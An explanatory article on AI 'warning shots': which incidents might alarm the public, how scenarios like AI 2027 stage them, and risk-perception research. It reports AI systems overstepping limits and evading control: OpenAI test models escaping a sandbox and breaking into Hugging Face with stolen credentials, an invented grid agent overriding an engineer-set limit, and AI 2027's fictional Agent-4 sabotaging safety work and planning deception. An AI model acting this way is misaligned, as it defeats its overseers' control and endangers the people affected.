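# Which AI incident might serve as the first warning shot, and how much notice each type would get

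## What an AI warning shot is and how candidate events are compared

An AI warning shot is an event, short of catastrophe, that makes many people take a larger future danger from AI seriously. That danger is usually that people lose control of systems more capable than themselves, or that someone uses such systems to kill on a very large scale. People who write about these dangers often expect a smaller shock to come first, and some count on it because a government that arguments can't persuade to restrict AI might do so after an accident. They agree much less about what the shock would be, with candidates ranging from a faked video in an election to a failed attempt at a bioweapon. As of December 2026, several of these have happened in some form.

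The phrase "warning shot" is now also used outside specialist forums. In July 2026 OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, disclosed that models it was testing had escaped an isolated environment and used stolen credentials to break into the servers of Hugging Face, a hub where developers share AI models. *OpenAI says rogue AI models broke free from human control* (Ortutay, Huamani and O'Brien, 2026) quoted Nate Soares, who wants the development of more capable AI to stop, as saying "we've got to take this as a warning shot".

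### Where the term comes from, and its neighbours

AISafety.info's *What is a "warning shot"?*, an entry on a question-and-answer site about AI risk, credits the first use of the phrase in AI safety writing to the researcher Paul Christiano. Christiano (2019) used it in *What failure looks like* but did not define it. He described a world in which AI systems that seek influence occasionally fail in spectacular ways, such as an automated corporation running off with the money. People there understand the problem in general, but they cannot tell how large it is and fixing it is expensive, so they may not respond until there is a clear warning shot. He added that if people are good at stopping small failures early, they may never get a medium-sized warning shot. Later writers have taken a more hopeful view from him. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025), a mathematical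 model of the race between AI developers, cites him for the prediction that a limited disaster would set off global cooperation, which his essay does not make.

The term "warning shot" is easily confused with "warning sign" and "fire alarm". A warning sign is any event that raises concern about a danger, whether or not it does harm. The *Warning shot* entry on the EA Forum, the effective altruism movement's discussion site, gives an exceptionally persuasive book as a possible example. A fire alarm is an event that creates common knowledge of danger, meaning that everyone knows the danger is real and knows that everyone else knows it too.

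The fire alarm idea comes from Eliezer Yudkowsky's *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence* (2017), which builds on a 1968 experiment by the psychologists Latané and Darley. They let smoke into a room where students were filling out a questionnaire. Of eight groups of three, five did not report the smoke, even when it made them cough. Students who were alone responded 75% of the time, but those sitting with two actors who feigned indifference responded only 10% of the time. Yudkowsky's interpretation was that the students had enough evidence but didn't feel allowed to look frightened, and that an alarm bell makes it acceptable to do so. He argued that no future advance would do this for artificial general intelligence, or AGI, a system as capable as people across the board. Katja Grace (2021) examined the argument at length and doubted parts of it. She pointed out that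 people often ignore real fire alarms, and that groups do come to recognize dangers without one, ordinarily because evidence accumulates and a few people risk embarrassment by speaking early.

So a fire alarm need not involve any damage, but a warning shot usually involves damage or at least a misbehaving system. *Examples of Warning Signs* (2023), a list of historical cases from the research group AI Impacts, acknowledges that in practice writers use the terms interchangeably.

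### How strict the definition should be

In the loosest definition AISafety.info gives, a warning shot is any AI-caused event that inspires concern, including an escape attempt that engineers catch before it does harm. The EA Forum entry defines the term much more narrowly, as a global catastrophe that lowers the risk of something even worse by frightening people.

Other definitions set no minimum level of harm but require a certain reaction. Daniel Kokotajlo (2020), in *What are the most plausible AI safety warning shot scenarios*, defined a warning shot as an event that changes the minds of more than half of the relevant people (mainly governments and AI researchers) who had dismissed the risk of extinction from AI. A later proposal requires more than half of policymakers to want to stop AI development. The prediction-market question *Will there be a warning shot before October 20, 2026?*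 requires a change in conduct. A single event must make at least two of six named organisations, including OpenAI and Google, sharply change direction and put much more effort into alignment, the work of making AI systems pursue the goals people intend.

Much of the disagreement about whether warning shots will ever come is about this bar. Kokotajlo doubted that they would. His example of a warning shot was an AI system that tries to take over the world and gets no further than North Korea, and he thought the range between "too stupid to do significant damage" and "too smart to fail" was very narrow. A commenter answered that AI employees would embezzle funds and AI assistants would threaten their users long before that, and that these incidents would persuade most people there was a serious problem. Kokotajlo replied that sceptics would dismiss an embezzlement as an isolated case, so it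 might persuade 10% of them but never 50%. He also conceded that his definition had unfairly required a single event, when a series of smaller ones could have the same effect and was much more likely.

Requiring mass death for an event to count as a warning shot seems wrong, given the historical record. According to AI Impacts, the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979 did harm too small to measure. Yet it reinforced a tightening of safety rules that was already under way, and for decades afterwards no company began building a new nuclear plant in the United States. COVID-19 killed millions and may have come from a laboratory, but no significant change in policy on risky virus research followed.

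Requiring a warning shot to prompt action has a different problem, because people can become frightened and still not change course. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* models this formally. It assumes that a disaster harms the leading developer and the following one equally, so the harm cancels out when each compares racing with holding back. A warning shot raises everyone's estimate of that harm but doesn't change the comparison. If each developer rates its own odds above its rival's, the shock even speeds up the race. The result also assumes that the winner takes nearly everything, and the model allows an exception when the event is severe enough for governments to impose liability or profit-sharing. Still, it is a good reason to treat alarm and response separately.

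### The candidate events

Seven types of event come up again and again.

| Type | What would happen | Usual cause | Pace |
|---|---|---|---|
| Election deepfake | Realistic fake audio or video of a candidate misleads voters just before a vote. | Misuse | Acute |
| Market crash | AI trading systems react to one another and drive prices down. | Accident | Acute |
| Cyberattack | Attackers use AI to break into the computers behind a service such as water, fuel or banking. | Misuse | Acute |
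| Rogue agent or lab accident | An AI system escapes a test or acts outside its operators' limits. | Loss of control | Acute |
| Biosecurity near-miss | Someone uses AI to work towards a dangerous pathogen and fails, or the authorities step in. | Misuse | Acute |
| Military accident | An AI-guided weapon or targeting system hits the wrong people. | Accident | Acute |
| Slow harm | Job losses, or psychological harm among chatbot users, mount over months or years. | Often none of the three | Diffuse |

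Misuse is harm done by people who use AI as a tool. Loss of control means that a system acts outside what its operators allowed, in a way they did not intend. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (Barnett and Scher, 2025) separates the two at the scale of catastrophe, and the same distinction works for smaller events. A third category is accidents, in which a system does the job its operators gave it, but does it badly. Accidents and losses of control can be hard to tell apart. OpenAI's testers, for example, had asked their models to attempt advanced attacks and had loosened the safeguards, so one could blame what followed on a badly built test. The label matters because it affects which remedies people consider. After misuse they ask who had access, and after an accident they ask for better testing. Only a loss of control directly raises the question of whether anyone should build more capable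 systems. Slow harms fit none of these categories well, since a system that displaces a clerk is working as its makers intended.

The simpler way to divide harms is by pace. Acute harm happens at one time and place, while diffuse harm is spread over many people and a long period. *Designing escalation criteria for international AI incident response* (2026) gives a clear example of diffuse harm. OpenAI had disclosed that roughly 500,000 ChatGPT users a week showed risk factors for psychosis, mania or suicidal thoughts. The paper's criteria classify this as a case to escalate, though the paper notes that it had "no discrete trigger event". Specialists with a checklist can catch such a pattern, but the public has no single event to react to.

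### From eight conditions to four questions

In 2026 a group of AI governance researchers drew up a framework for judging candidates in advance. To lead to effective action, they argued, an event has to meet eight conditions:

- It is likely, in the sense that present knowledge makes it plausible.
- It is timely, and comes before the chance of a preventive response has gone.
- It is visceral: people notice it and it makes an impression on them.
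- It is sudden, so that a society experiences a shared moment and does not slowly get used to a new normal.
- It is unexpected, far enough outside what onlookers thought plausible that they cannot write it off as a fluke.
- People attribute it to AI and find the link hard to deny. Whether AI was really responsible is not critical.
- It produces backlash, which is hostility to further AI development, where the alternative is a call for more AI.
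- A policy response is ready, with well-placed advocates behind it.

The researchers favour a halt to frontier AI development, and the seventh condition reflects this. Someone who thinks better AI defence is the right response to an AI cyberattack would not count the absence of backlash as a failure. The other conditions do not depend on support for a halt. After grading several types of event, the researchers thought it quite plausible that no warning shot would bring an adequate response.

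Several of the conditions overlap, and most of what they cover fits into four questions. Visibility is how many people learn of an event and how soon. It depends partly on suddenness and on the part of "visceral" that means being noticed. Attribution is whether people come to see AI as a cause, rightly or wrongly. Resonance is how strongly the event moves people once they know of it, which includes surprise and the rest of "visceral." These three make up an event's salience, or how strongly it holds the attention of the public and decision makers. Political scientists have studied what makes events salient since long before AI. Timeliness is whether the event comes early enough for a response to prevent the greater danger. It includes likelihood, because the event has to happen to prompt a response.

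Backlash is not a separate question in this comparison because it depends largely on the answers to the others, above all on what exactly people blame. Whether a policy is ready is also left out, because it depends more on the politics of the moment than on the type of event. The framework's own grading omits it too. Readiness does affect how early a warning shot needs to come, since a parliament with a bill already drafted can use one that comes late.

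### An invented example: the power cut

Suppose a regional electricity company lets an AI agent, a program that plans and carries out tasks by itself, manage the load on its network. To keep costs under a target, the agent overrides a limit the engineers had set and switches off three substations on a cold January evening, leaving 400,000 people without power for nine hours.

In this scenario, everyone in the region knows about the power cut within minutes, and it gets decent coverage in the rest of the country for a day or two. But it probably fails as a warning shot because people don't attribute it to AI. The company first reports a switching fault, because that is what the control room saw. An engineer finds the agent's log four days later, and the regulator doesn't publish its findings until the autumn, by which time people have settled on old cables or foreign hackers as the cause.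 If the engineer found and leaked the log on the first morning, people would hear about the agent's role in the same power cut before settling on another explanation.

Resonance is moderate. Nine hours without heating is miserable, and dangerous for a few people, but power cuts are familiar. When hackers cut power to about 230,000 people in Ukraine for a few hours in 2015, the attack made little lasting impression outside the security community. The overridden limit is the most disturbing detail, but it needs explaining.

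An incident's timeliness depends on the year it happens. While only a few networks run on such agents, companies can switch the agents off and regulators can easily write rules. Once most networks depend on them, companies are more likely to patch the software, perhaps adding a second AI system to watch the first.

### Whether any event warns by itself

The power cut also illustrates the main objection to the idea, which is that no event is a warning shot in itself. The essayist Gwern writes that a warning shot is "a conclusion, not a fact or observation". By definition nothing terrible has happened yet, so people can disagree about whether an event is a warning or a minor bug. His example is Sydney, the personality that Microsoft's Bing chatbot displayed in 2023. It threatened users, Microsoft patched it, and the threats became a joke. Soares's remark about the Hugging Face break-in also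 fits the objection, since he was urging people to take the break-in as a warning shot.

Some campaigners for a pause in AI development say it is a myth that a warning shot will win the argument for them. They imagine an AI system that kills several thousand intensive-care patients. One hospital reports a power failure and another a bad software update, lawyers look for other explanations, and by the time investigators find the cause, the public has moved on or is arguing about end-of-life care. Forecasts by people sceptical of AI risk give this view some support. When the psychologist Philip Tetlock brought together people who disagreed about AI risk, the sceptics put the chance of catastrophe at 0.10%. They expected to raise that only to 0.25% after an escalating series of incidents that killed 100,000 people or did more than $10 billion of damage.

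The same campaigners reply that if an event means nothing without a prior idea of its meaning, people can spread that idea beforehand. *Warning shots risk in the age of epistemological collapse* gives the example of Sputnik, the satellite the Soviet Union launched in 1957. Americans already knew that Soviet science was advancing, and the launch showed them what that implied. By 1959, the National Science Foundation's annual budget had tripled. But an event also has to surprise people, and those who have heard it predicted for years may not be surprised when it happens.

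Having prepared experts is not enough either. Yudkowsky and Soares (2025), in *Will there be warning shots?*, point out that biosecurity specialists had worried about laboratory leaks for years before COVID-19, yet research that makes viruses more dangerous continued largely unhindered around the world. Their example of a shock that did produce drastic action is the attacks of September 11, 2001. The United States went on to overthrow the government of Iraq, a country that had little to do with the attacks. Some American officials had already wanted to do this, and the attacks gave them the opportunity.

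## The first shocks that published AI scenarios describe

An AI scenario is a story, with dates, about how AI might develop over the coming years. Its author has to decide what the warning shot is, who finds out and whether anyone changes course. The best-known example is *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and colleagues, 2025), whose lead author, Daniel Kokotajlo, doubted in 2020 that warning shots would come. The main public shock in its plot is a leaked document.

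### What the shocks are

*AI 2027* follows OpenBrain, a fictional American company that stands in for whichever developer is ahead. In September 2027, its safety researchers find signs that Agent-4, a system better than any human at AI research, is working against them. Agent-4 does better at some safety tasks when noise is added to it, as if it had been sabotaging them. Probes of its internal activity also keep picking up thoughts of deception and takeover. The researchers don't have proof, but they write a memo about their concerns, which a whistleblower leaks to the *New York Times* in October.

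The resulting article also reveals that Agent-4 has alarming bioweapons abilities and could do most office jobs. Congress issues subpoenas, European leaders hold summits to demand a pause, and 20% of Americans name AI as the country's most important problem. The White House sets up a committee of officials and company leaders to oversee OpenBrain. The committee votes 6–4 to keep using Agent-4. All this happens even though Agent-4 hasn't escaped or hurt anyone.

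Two earlier events in the story have less effect on the public. By late 2026 the job market for junior programmers is in turmoil, many people fear they will be next, and 10,000 of them protest in Washington. But the stock market has risen 30% over the year, and the protest changes nothing. In February 2027 Chinese spies steal an earlier model, Agent-2. The White House adds military and intelligence staff to OpenBrain's security team and authorises cyberattacks on the Chinese project, but the public plays no part.

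Rudolf Laine's *A History of the Future, 2025-2040* (2025) has no moment like the leak. One heading compares AGI to a frog being boiled, after the saying that a frog won't jump out of water that heats slowly enough. In 2026 AI makes software very cheap to produce, and consumers are amazed for a few weeks and then get used to it. Companies almost stop hiring new programmers, but the people who lose out are too few, and vote too rarely, to matter politically. The stock market does fall near the end of the year. Investors sell partly because OpenAI's newest model has disappointed them and software has begun to seem boring, so they want better AI.

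Laine also includes an event that sounds like a warning shot but isn't treated as one. In late 2026, an AI agent that has made money from joke cryptocurrencies emails strangers until one gives it an ID, then uses the ID to register a company. In 2019, Christiano used an automated corporation as an example of a spectacular failure. In Laine's scenario, the AI-run businesses that follow aren't very competitive and often depend on customers who find them a novelty.

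The most widely noticed scenario of 2026 was about the economy. In February Citrini Research, a small investment research firm, and the investor Alap Shah published "The 2028 Global Intelligence Crisis", written as a memo from June 2028. In the story, according to Bloomberg's *Wall Street Doesn’t Know What to Think About AI Anymore* (2026), AI agents replace huge numbers of office workers, and consumer spending collapses. Unemployment reaches 10.2%, and the S&P 500 index of large American companies falls 38% from a 2026 peak of around 8,000, according to Baseline Crypto's newsletter *Is the Global Intelligence Crisis a Crypto Opportunity*. The section titles, listed with Askwho Casts AI's audio version, show the damage spreading from one sector to the whole financial system.

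In some scenarios, AI falls short of expectations. *Advanced AI*, a set of scenarios from the European think tank CFG, includes The Plateau, in which a shortage of data limits progress by 2026 and American investment stalls.

| Scenario | First shocks | Who reveals them | Reaction | What changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *AI 2027*, late 2026 | Junior programmers struggle to find work | Nobody in particular | 10,000 people protest in Washington | Very little |
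| *AI 2027*, October 2027 | A memo suggests that a secret AI is working against its makers | A whistleblower, through the *New York Times* | Public backlash, subpoenas, foreign demands for a pause | A new oversight committee, which votes to continue |
| *A History of the Future, 2025-2040*, late 2026 | Technology shares fall | Investors | A few months of bad news | OpenAI releases a more reliable model and raises more money |
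| Citrini essay, up to June 2028 | AI agents replace office workers | Economic data | Consumers spend less | High unemployment and a market crash |
| CFG, The Plateau, 2026–27 | Progress slows, with no sudden event | Developers and users | American investment stalls | Smaller, cheaper models spread |

### What the shock does in the plot

*AI 2027* splits into two endings at the leak. Kokotajlo and his co-authors first wrote the ending in which OpenBrain races ahead, then went back to the leak and wrote another in which it slows down and humans stay in control. The memo and the public outcry are the same in both, so even in their story the warning doesn't settle the outcome. The outcome depends on a committee decision that two changed votes would have reversed.

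In the racing version, the reaction comes too late. By October, Agent-4 runs much of OpenBrain's daily work, including its cybersecurity, and a Chinese competitor is only two months behind. Anyone on the committee who wants to stop has to accept losing that lead. The leak does well on visibility, attribution and resonance, since a major newspaper reports it, the memo is about an AI system, and the public already distrusts AI. It fails on timeliness because, in the narrative, the last month in which people have any plausible chance of staying in control is probably just two months later.

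Governments in these scenarios also appease discontented citizens with policies that help people who might lose their income but don't slow the development of more capable systems. In *AI 2027*, the White House knows in August 2027 that AI is unpopular, so it offers job training and unemployment insurance, points to the booming stock market and concentrates on beating China. In Laine's scenario, the European Union passes a law in 2028 that requires human involvement in many company and government tasks. By the early 2030s, the law has created whole hierarchies of paid jobs in which AI does the work.

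Fear of a rival has a similar effect. After the leak, the technology industry and the intelligence agencies insist that America is in an arms race and has to win. In November China's leader, frightened by evidence that the systems can't be trusted, offers large concessions in exchange for a pause. OpenBrain's leaders tell the President that they shouldn't stop while they are winning, and he agrees.

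Laine's history adds that a reaction can go wrong when people with other aims take over the movement. Politicians worried about office jobs capture the campaign group PauseAI. Newspapers and unions pick up safety arguments they don't quite understand and use them to protect their members' work. When Anthropic tells the President in late 2027 that it has built AGI, government officials don't see why this model matters more than the last one.

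In *AI 2027*, the absence of an early shock makes the public harder to warn later. By December 2027, people remember warnings about AI-enabled bioweapons, mass disinformation and stock market flash crashes. None of these happened, so the public dismisses those who say that Agent-4's successor is gathering power. The bioweapons warning was well founded, though. In July, outside testers had found that an OpenBrain model could guide amateurs through designing a bioweapon, and only its resistance to manipulation kept it from being useful to terrorists.

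### How the authors chose their events

A scenario is evidence of what its author finds plausible. Its value as evidence of anything more depends partly on how the author chose the events, and those methods vary a good deal.

Kokotajlo wrote *What 2026 Looks Like* (Kokotajlo, 2021) one year at a time, starting with 2022 and treating each year's events as true when he wrote the next. He admitted that he "had to make a bunch of stuff up" to reach the level of detail he wanted. The *AI 2027* team used the same method. They also ran about 25 tabletop exercises, in which participants act as the decision makers in a situation, and got feedback from more than 100 people. They scrapped their first complete version and started again. They say they weren't trying to reach any particular ending.

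In the preface to its essay, quoted in OODA Loop's *The 2028 Global Intelligence Crisis*, Citrini calls the piece "a scenario, not a prediction" and says its only purpose is to model a relatively unexplored possibility. That is a good reason to write about the possibility, but it doesn't make it likely. CFG arranged its scenarios along two axes, the speed of AI progress and how concentrated AI development is, which helps to cover a range of futures but doesn't rank them by likelihood.

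A more recent scenario, *AI 2040* (Kokotajlo, Larsen and colleagues, 2026), describes how decisive action by the American and Chinese governments delays superintelligence, meaning AI far better than people at every kind of thinking, from 2030 to 2040. Kokotajlo's group offers it as a recommendation that is plausible enough to aim for, not as a forecast. The governments in it act in time because the plan requires it, so their success is weak evidence about how real governments would respond to a shock.

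### What kind of evidence a scenario is

Adding detail makes a scenario more useful but less likely to come true. In AXRP's interview *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), Lifland, one of the *AI 2027* team, said that vague claims are more likely to be right, but specific ones are worth working through even if each one is improbable. If a scenario contains six events, and each has a 70% chance of happening given the ones before it, the whole scenario has only about a 12% chance of happening as written. The leak in *AI 2027* requires at least a dangerous system, researchers who notice the danger, a memo, an employee willing to leak the memo and a newspaper willing to print it.

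Kokotajlo and his co-authors consider their forecast up to the end of 2026 much better grounded than the rest, because it mostly extends existing trends. The protest over jobs falls within that period, and the leak comes after it. When they published, 2027 was their single most likely year for AGI, but their median estimates were somewhat later. In Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, the blogger Scott Alexander, who also worked on the scenario, suggested thinking of it as an "80th percentile fast scenario", meaning he saw roughly a four in five chance that events would move more slowly.

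Some events also suit a story better than others. Alexander rewrote the team's material in an engaging style, and the introduction credits him with "the fun parts" of the story. A leak to the *New York Times* makes a good scene because it has a date, a headline and an obvious cause. Ten thousand companies each hiring two fewer graduates would be much harder to write about, although the effect on people's lives might be larger. Laine's history shows that a writer can do without a central shock, though the result may be less dramatic.

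A less obvious bias is that these scenarios favor warnings that fail. In a story about losing control of AI, any warning has to fail, because a successful one would end the plot. The number of failed warnings in these scenarios may therefore reflect only the needs of the plot, and not how often real warnings would fail.

These scenarios are not independent of each other either, because Kokotajlo wrote or co-wrote three of them. In *AI 2027*, some of OpenBrain's executives and researchers respond to the memo by calling the evidence inconclusive, which fits his 2020 prediction about sceptics. The scene illustrates his view well but isn't further evidence for it.

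The case for scenarios as rehearsal seems stronger. The *AI 2027* team compare their work to the American military's exercises about a war over Taiwan, and say that describing the whole scenario made them notice questions they had missed. *A 2032 Takeoff Story* (2025) had a similar effect on its author, who wrote it over three Sundays, looked into some subjects more closely as a result, and no longer fully agreed with it by the time it was published. Rehearsal could also prepare readers for a warning shot, since someone who has read about OpenBrain's memo might take a real memo more seriously.

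Readers can also react to the story itself. Citrini published its essay on a Sunday, and according to Baseline Crypto it drew more than 22 million views on the social network X. By Wednesday Bloomberg was reporting that the week's market dip might be the first partly caused by a self-published work of fiction. Fears about AI had already set off several waves of selling over the previous year, so the essay was at most a partial cause. The trading firm Citadel Securities soon published a rebuttal arguing that the real crisis was ignorance of basic macroeconomics, as Lichtenberg (2026) reported in *Citadel Securities demolishes viral AI doomsday essay*. Still, some investors apparently took a future economic danger from AI seriously enough to sell shares before anything had happened, though selling shares doesn't require anyone to agree on a policy.

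### The staged shocks against the record

*AI 2027*'s predictions about technology have been fairly accurate. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found that measurable progress was running at about 65% of the predicted pace, which they revised to about 75% in July. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) used an estimate from the evaluation group METR to calculate that, by November, AI was speeding up AI development by as much as the scenario had predicted for five months later.

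The scenario was less accurate about how the public would learn of an AI out of control. OpenAI itself disclosed the Hugging Face break-in in July 2026, fifteen months before the fictional whistleblower goes to the press. In the story, Agent-4 is capable and has hostile goals, but it has no reason to try anything as dramatic as an escape because it gains more by waiting. OpenAI's models were capable enough to break out and did, but they didn't stay hidden. This is some evidence against Kokotajlo's 2020 doubts about warning shots.

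Laine expected the market to fall in late 2026, partly because of disappointment with AI. The February dip came months earlier, and the essay that contributed to it was about AI working too well. He also expected researchers to keep catching models being deceptive, but in artificial tests or in situations too messy to interpret. OpenAI's models were also being tested, but they got out of the test environment.

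The Plateau seems to match events least closely. In that scenario, AI models in 2026 still make mistakes on basic reasoning tasks, whereas Lifland and colleagues report that METR estimated Anthropic was progressing about twice as fast as its historical rate. CFG meant its scenarios to cover both slow and fast futures, so at least one was bound not to match events. Citrini's crisis can't be judged until 2028.

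Kokotajlo's 2021 scenario has had the longest test. The *AI 2027* team acknowledge that it got many things wrong, but they list four successes, all of which he predicted more than a year before ChatGPT appeared:

- models that reason step by step in writing
- better results from giving models more computing power while they answer
- sweeping American controls on exports of AI chips
- training runs costing $100 million

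These are impressive predictions about technology and government policy. None of them is about a public shock or how people would react to one.

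## Why some events gain public attention and others do not

Since the 1970s, political scientists have studied which events push a problem onto a government's agenda, and psychologists have studied which dangers frighten people and why these are often not the deadliest. Most of this research has been on earthquakes, oil spills and nuclear accidents.

Public attention affects who decides AI policy. According to *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (2025), most people favour strong regulation of AI but rank the issue low compared with others, and elites and institutions mostly decide what happens on such issues. The paper appeared eight months before OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face break-in, so the ranking may have changed.

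### What makes an event a focusing event

The standard account comes from Thomas Birkland, in *After Disaster* (1997). He defined a potential focusing event by five features:

- It is sudden, so nobody has time to prepare a position.
- It is relatively rare. An accident that happens every week becomes a statistic.
- It does harm, or gives people good reason to expect greater harm later. An event without victims can therefore qualify.
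- The harm falls mainly on one place or one group with a common interest, which means there are identifiable victims.
- Policymakers and the public learn of it at almost the same time.

Timing matters because officials and companies usually know about a problem before the public does, and they can use the head start to decide how to describe it or to keep it quiet. An earthquake gives them no head start, but many AI incidents do. OpenAI had its figures on users at risk of psychosis or suicide before the public did, and an AI developer whose system misbehaves in a test can write the first account of what happened.

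Birkland included the word "potential" because an event with all five features may still change nothing. Whether it leads to change depends on what people do with it afterwards, which is close to Gwern's point that a warning shot is a conclusion people draw.

His comparison of earthquakes and hurricanes shows the effect people can have. Both kill people and destroy towns, but they led to different discussions in the US Congress. According to MIT OpenCourseWare lecture slides on the book, witnesses at hearings about a particular earthquake mostly talked about disaster relief, while those at other earthquake hearings mostly talked about the National Earthquake Hazards Reduction Program, which pays for research and safer building. Hurricane witnesses mostly talked about relief, whether or not the hearing was about a particular hurricane.

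The difference was largely in how well the advocates of prevention were organised. Seismologists and engineers formed a professional community that already wanted stricter building standards and could use each new earthquake to argue for them. In the years Birkland studied, no comparable community pressed for measures to prevent hurricane damage. A hurricane brought plenty of attention and money for rebuilding, but few people were in a position to use it to argue for doing anything differently next time.

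Oil spills and nuclear accidents have organised groups on both sides. When the tanker *Exxon Valdez* ran aground in Alaska in 1989, Congress had been debating oil spill liability for more than a decade. Environmental groups had pictures of oil-covered birds and a clear culprit, and Congress passed the Oil Pollution Act the following year. A nuclear accident leaves much less to photograph. After Three Mile Island, opponents of nuclear power could say the reactor had nearly failed catastrophically, while the industry could say the containment building had worked.

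AI probably resembles nuclear power more than hurricanes, because both campaigners and a rich industry are ready to interpret the next incident. If engineers stop a loss of control in time, campaigners could present it as evidence of danger, and the industry could present it as evidence that safeguards work.

### The policy window

Birkland refined an idea from John Kingdon's *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* (1984). Kingdon described policymaking as three largely independent streams. In the problem stream, people come to see a condition as something the government should fix. In the solution stream, specialists draft and revise proposals, often for years before anyone asks for them. The politics stream consists of elections, the public mood and pressure from interest groups.

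Major change becomes possible when the three come together, which Kingdon called a policy window. Someone has to join them, and Kingdon called these people policy entrepreneurs. They wait with a proposal ready and present it as the answer to whatever has just happened. Windows close quickly because officials may feel they have done enough, or another crisis may draw attention away.

Kingdon used the term "focusing event" for disasters, symbols that catch on, and policymakers' personal experiences, all of which can open a policy window. Birkland (2018) argues that this definition is too broad and prefers to reserve the term for sudden, unpredictable events.

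ChatGPT, released in November 2022, reached 100 million users in two months and quickly made AI a political subject. Several governments set up AI safety institutes, and Britain held an international summit at Bletchley Park, which produced only a non-binding declaration. In Kingdon's terms, the release opened a policy window, and a fairly productive one. But it is a doubtful case under Birkland's narrower definition of a focusing event, since nothing had gone wrong.

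### Dread, unknown risk and signal value

Neither theory explains why one accident horrifies people and another of the same size doesn't. The psychologist Paul Slovic studied this by asking people to rate hazards, and summarised his work in *Perception of risk* (1987). In the early studies, participants judged how risky 30 hazards were, including nuclear power, handguns and X-rays. They then rated each one on nine characteristics, such as whether people choose to run the risk, whether they can control it, how new it is and how likely an accident is to kill.

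Averaging the answers gives a table with a row for each hazard and a column for each characteristic. Many columns rise and fall together. Hazards that people rate as uncontrollable also tend to get high ratings for being fatal and catastrophic. Factor analysis is a statistical method that looks for a few underlying scores from which one could roughly rebuild the whole table. With two scores, the model is:

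rating ≈ (a × D) + (b × U) + remainder

Each hazard has its own scores, D and U, and each characteristic has its own values of a and b. "Catastrophic" has a large a and a small b, while "new" has a small a and a large b. Researchers name the two scores themselves afterwards, by looking at which characteristics depend on each.

Slovic described hazards using two scores, dread and unknown risk. Dread combines lack of control, catastrophic potential, fatal consequences and an unfair division of risks and benefits. Unknown risk is high for hazards that are new, invisible, slow to take effect and poorly understood by science. People rated nuclear power at or near the extreme on all the undesirable characteristics. X-rays also involve radiation, but people considered them familiar, more voluntary and much less dreadful.

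Ratings of dread and deadliness predicted the participants' overall judgements of risk almost perfectly. Experts instead judged risk roughly by deaths per year. Students and members of the League of Women Voters, an American civic organisation, ranked nuclear power the riskiest of the 30 hazards, but the experts ranked it twentieth.

Slovic used this map to explain why some accidents with few victims cause so much alarm. People treat an accident as information about the future, and he called the amount of information its signal value. A train crash may kill dozens of people but have little signal value, because people already know roughly how often trains crash. They may take a small leak at a reactor or a genetics laboratory as a sign that nobody fully understands the system and that worse could follow.

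A rough calculation shows that this needn't be irrational. Suppose you are 99% confident in engineers who say that a new technology will have one serious accident in 10,000 years, and you give a 1% chance to critics who say one in 100 years. If an accident happens within the first ten years, your confidence in the engineers should fall to about 51%, regardless of how many people the accident killed.

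Two factors don't always describe people's ratings of risks well. *Public health crisis as a stress test* examined American views of COVID-19, mpox and the vaccines for both. Deadliness and catastrophic impact were still grouped with dread, but for two of the four topics, lack of control and involuntary exposure formed a third factor. This may be relevant to AI, because people could feel that a system is out of anyone's control without expecting it to kill them.

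### How a small event becomes a large one

*The Social Amplification of Risk* (Kasperson, Renn, Slovic and colleagues, 1988) combined the psychology of risk with the study of media and institutions. It compared society to a stereo receiver that can turn a signal up or down, and divided the process into two stages.

In the first, information about the event passes through a series of "stations", including scientists, government agencies, journalists, activists and friends. Each one selects part of what it receives, adds meaning and sends it on. The signal tends to grow when coverage is heavy, experts contradict each other, or the story is dramatic or evokes a powerful image. During the Three Mile Island accident, for example, people heard that a hydrogen bubble might blow the top off the reactor within two days.

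In the second stage, people decide what the news means and act on it, which can do harm far from the original event. When Switzerland destroyed 200 tons of contaminated Vacherin Mont d'Or cheese, rival French producers were pleased at first, but then worldwide consumption of the cheese from all producers fell by more than 25%. An accident at one AI company could hurt its competitors in the same way. Some reactions also increase the physical danger. After Three Mile Island, operators around the world shut down and restarted reactors more often for safety checks, although shutting down and restarting are the riskiest stages of operation.

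The public can also take little interest in a well-documented danger. Kasperson and his colleagues give radon, smoking and driving without a seat belt as examples. One example they give of an event with high signal value is a regulator or executive resigning "in conscience", because people infer that the managers are hiding something. The leaked memo in *AI 2027* would have much the same effect. A public dispute between scientists might too, because people can take it to mean that the experts don't understand the danger. But AI researchers have had such a dispute for years, and people may be used to it by now.

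### Where AI falls on the map

Hardly any studies have placed AI directly on Slovic's two dimensions, dread and unknown risk. *Perceiving Digital Threats and Artificial Intelligence* (Carbone, Marcatto and colleagues, 2025) is the clearest attempt. In April 2025, 300 Italian workers, about half of them in IT, rated seven digital hazards on five aspects of dread and four of unknown risk. Generative AI was the only hazard they rated high on both dimensions. Malware, phishing and identity theft also scored fairly high on dread, but the workers felt they understood them.

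So an AI accident should carry more signal value than another phishing attack. But the same workers rated generative AI and ordinary internet browsing as the least risky of the seven hazards. For every hazard, workers who felt more dread also saw more risk, but unfamiliarity made little difference. The definition they received may also have affected their ratings. It described software that produces text, images and video, with ChatGPT as an example, so workers may have pictured a program that drafts emails rather than one that breaks into servers.

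Brauner, Liehner and colleagues (2024) surveyed a representative sample of 1,100 people about the risks and benefits of AI. Dolan (2025) reported in *A major new study charts the surprising ways people weigh AI's risks* that perceived usefulness shaped respondents' evaluations more than fear did. An accident involving a tool that people use every day would have to overcome their sense that the tool is useful.

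Other surveys measure what people worry about without using Slovic's dimensions. *Latent Profiles of AI Risk Perception* (Rafe et al., 2026) sorted 5,255 American adults into four groups based on their survey answers. The largest group, at 43%, was very concerned about AI but not at the top of the scale. Another 29% were in a group called Extreme Alarm. Members of this group had a 94% chance of being extremely concerned about AI impersonation and a 74% chance of being that concerned about job loss, the lowest figure for the six worries in the survey. None of the six was about losing control of AI. This group also rated speeding, drunk driving and phone use at the wheel as more serious problems than the other groups did, so some of its alarm may reflect a general tendency to see danger.

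*What People See (and Miss) About Generative AI Risks* (Li, Bickersteth et al., 2026) reports a survey of 960 people in the United States about how generative AI fails. It recommends that public education about AI start from how people encounter the technology in everyday life. If that is right, people will more easily understand an accident that resembles something they have seen their own chatbot do than one inside a research cluster.

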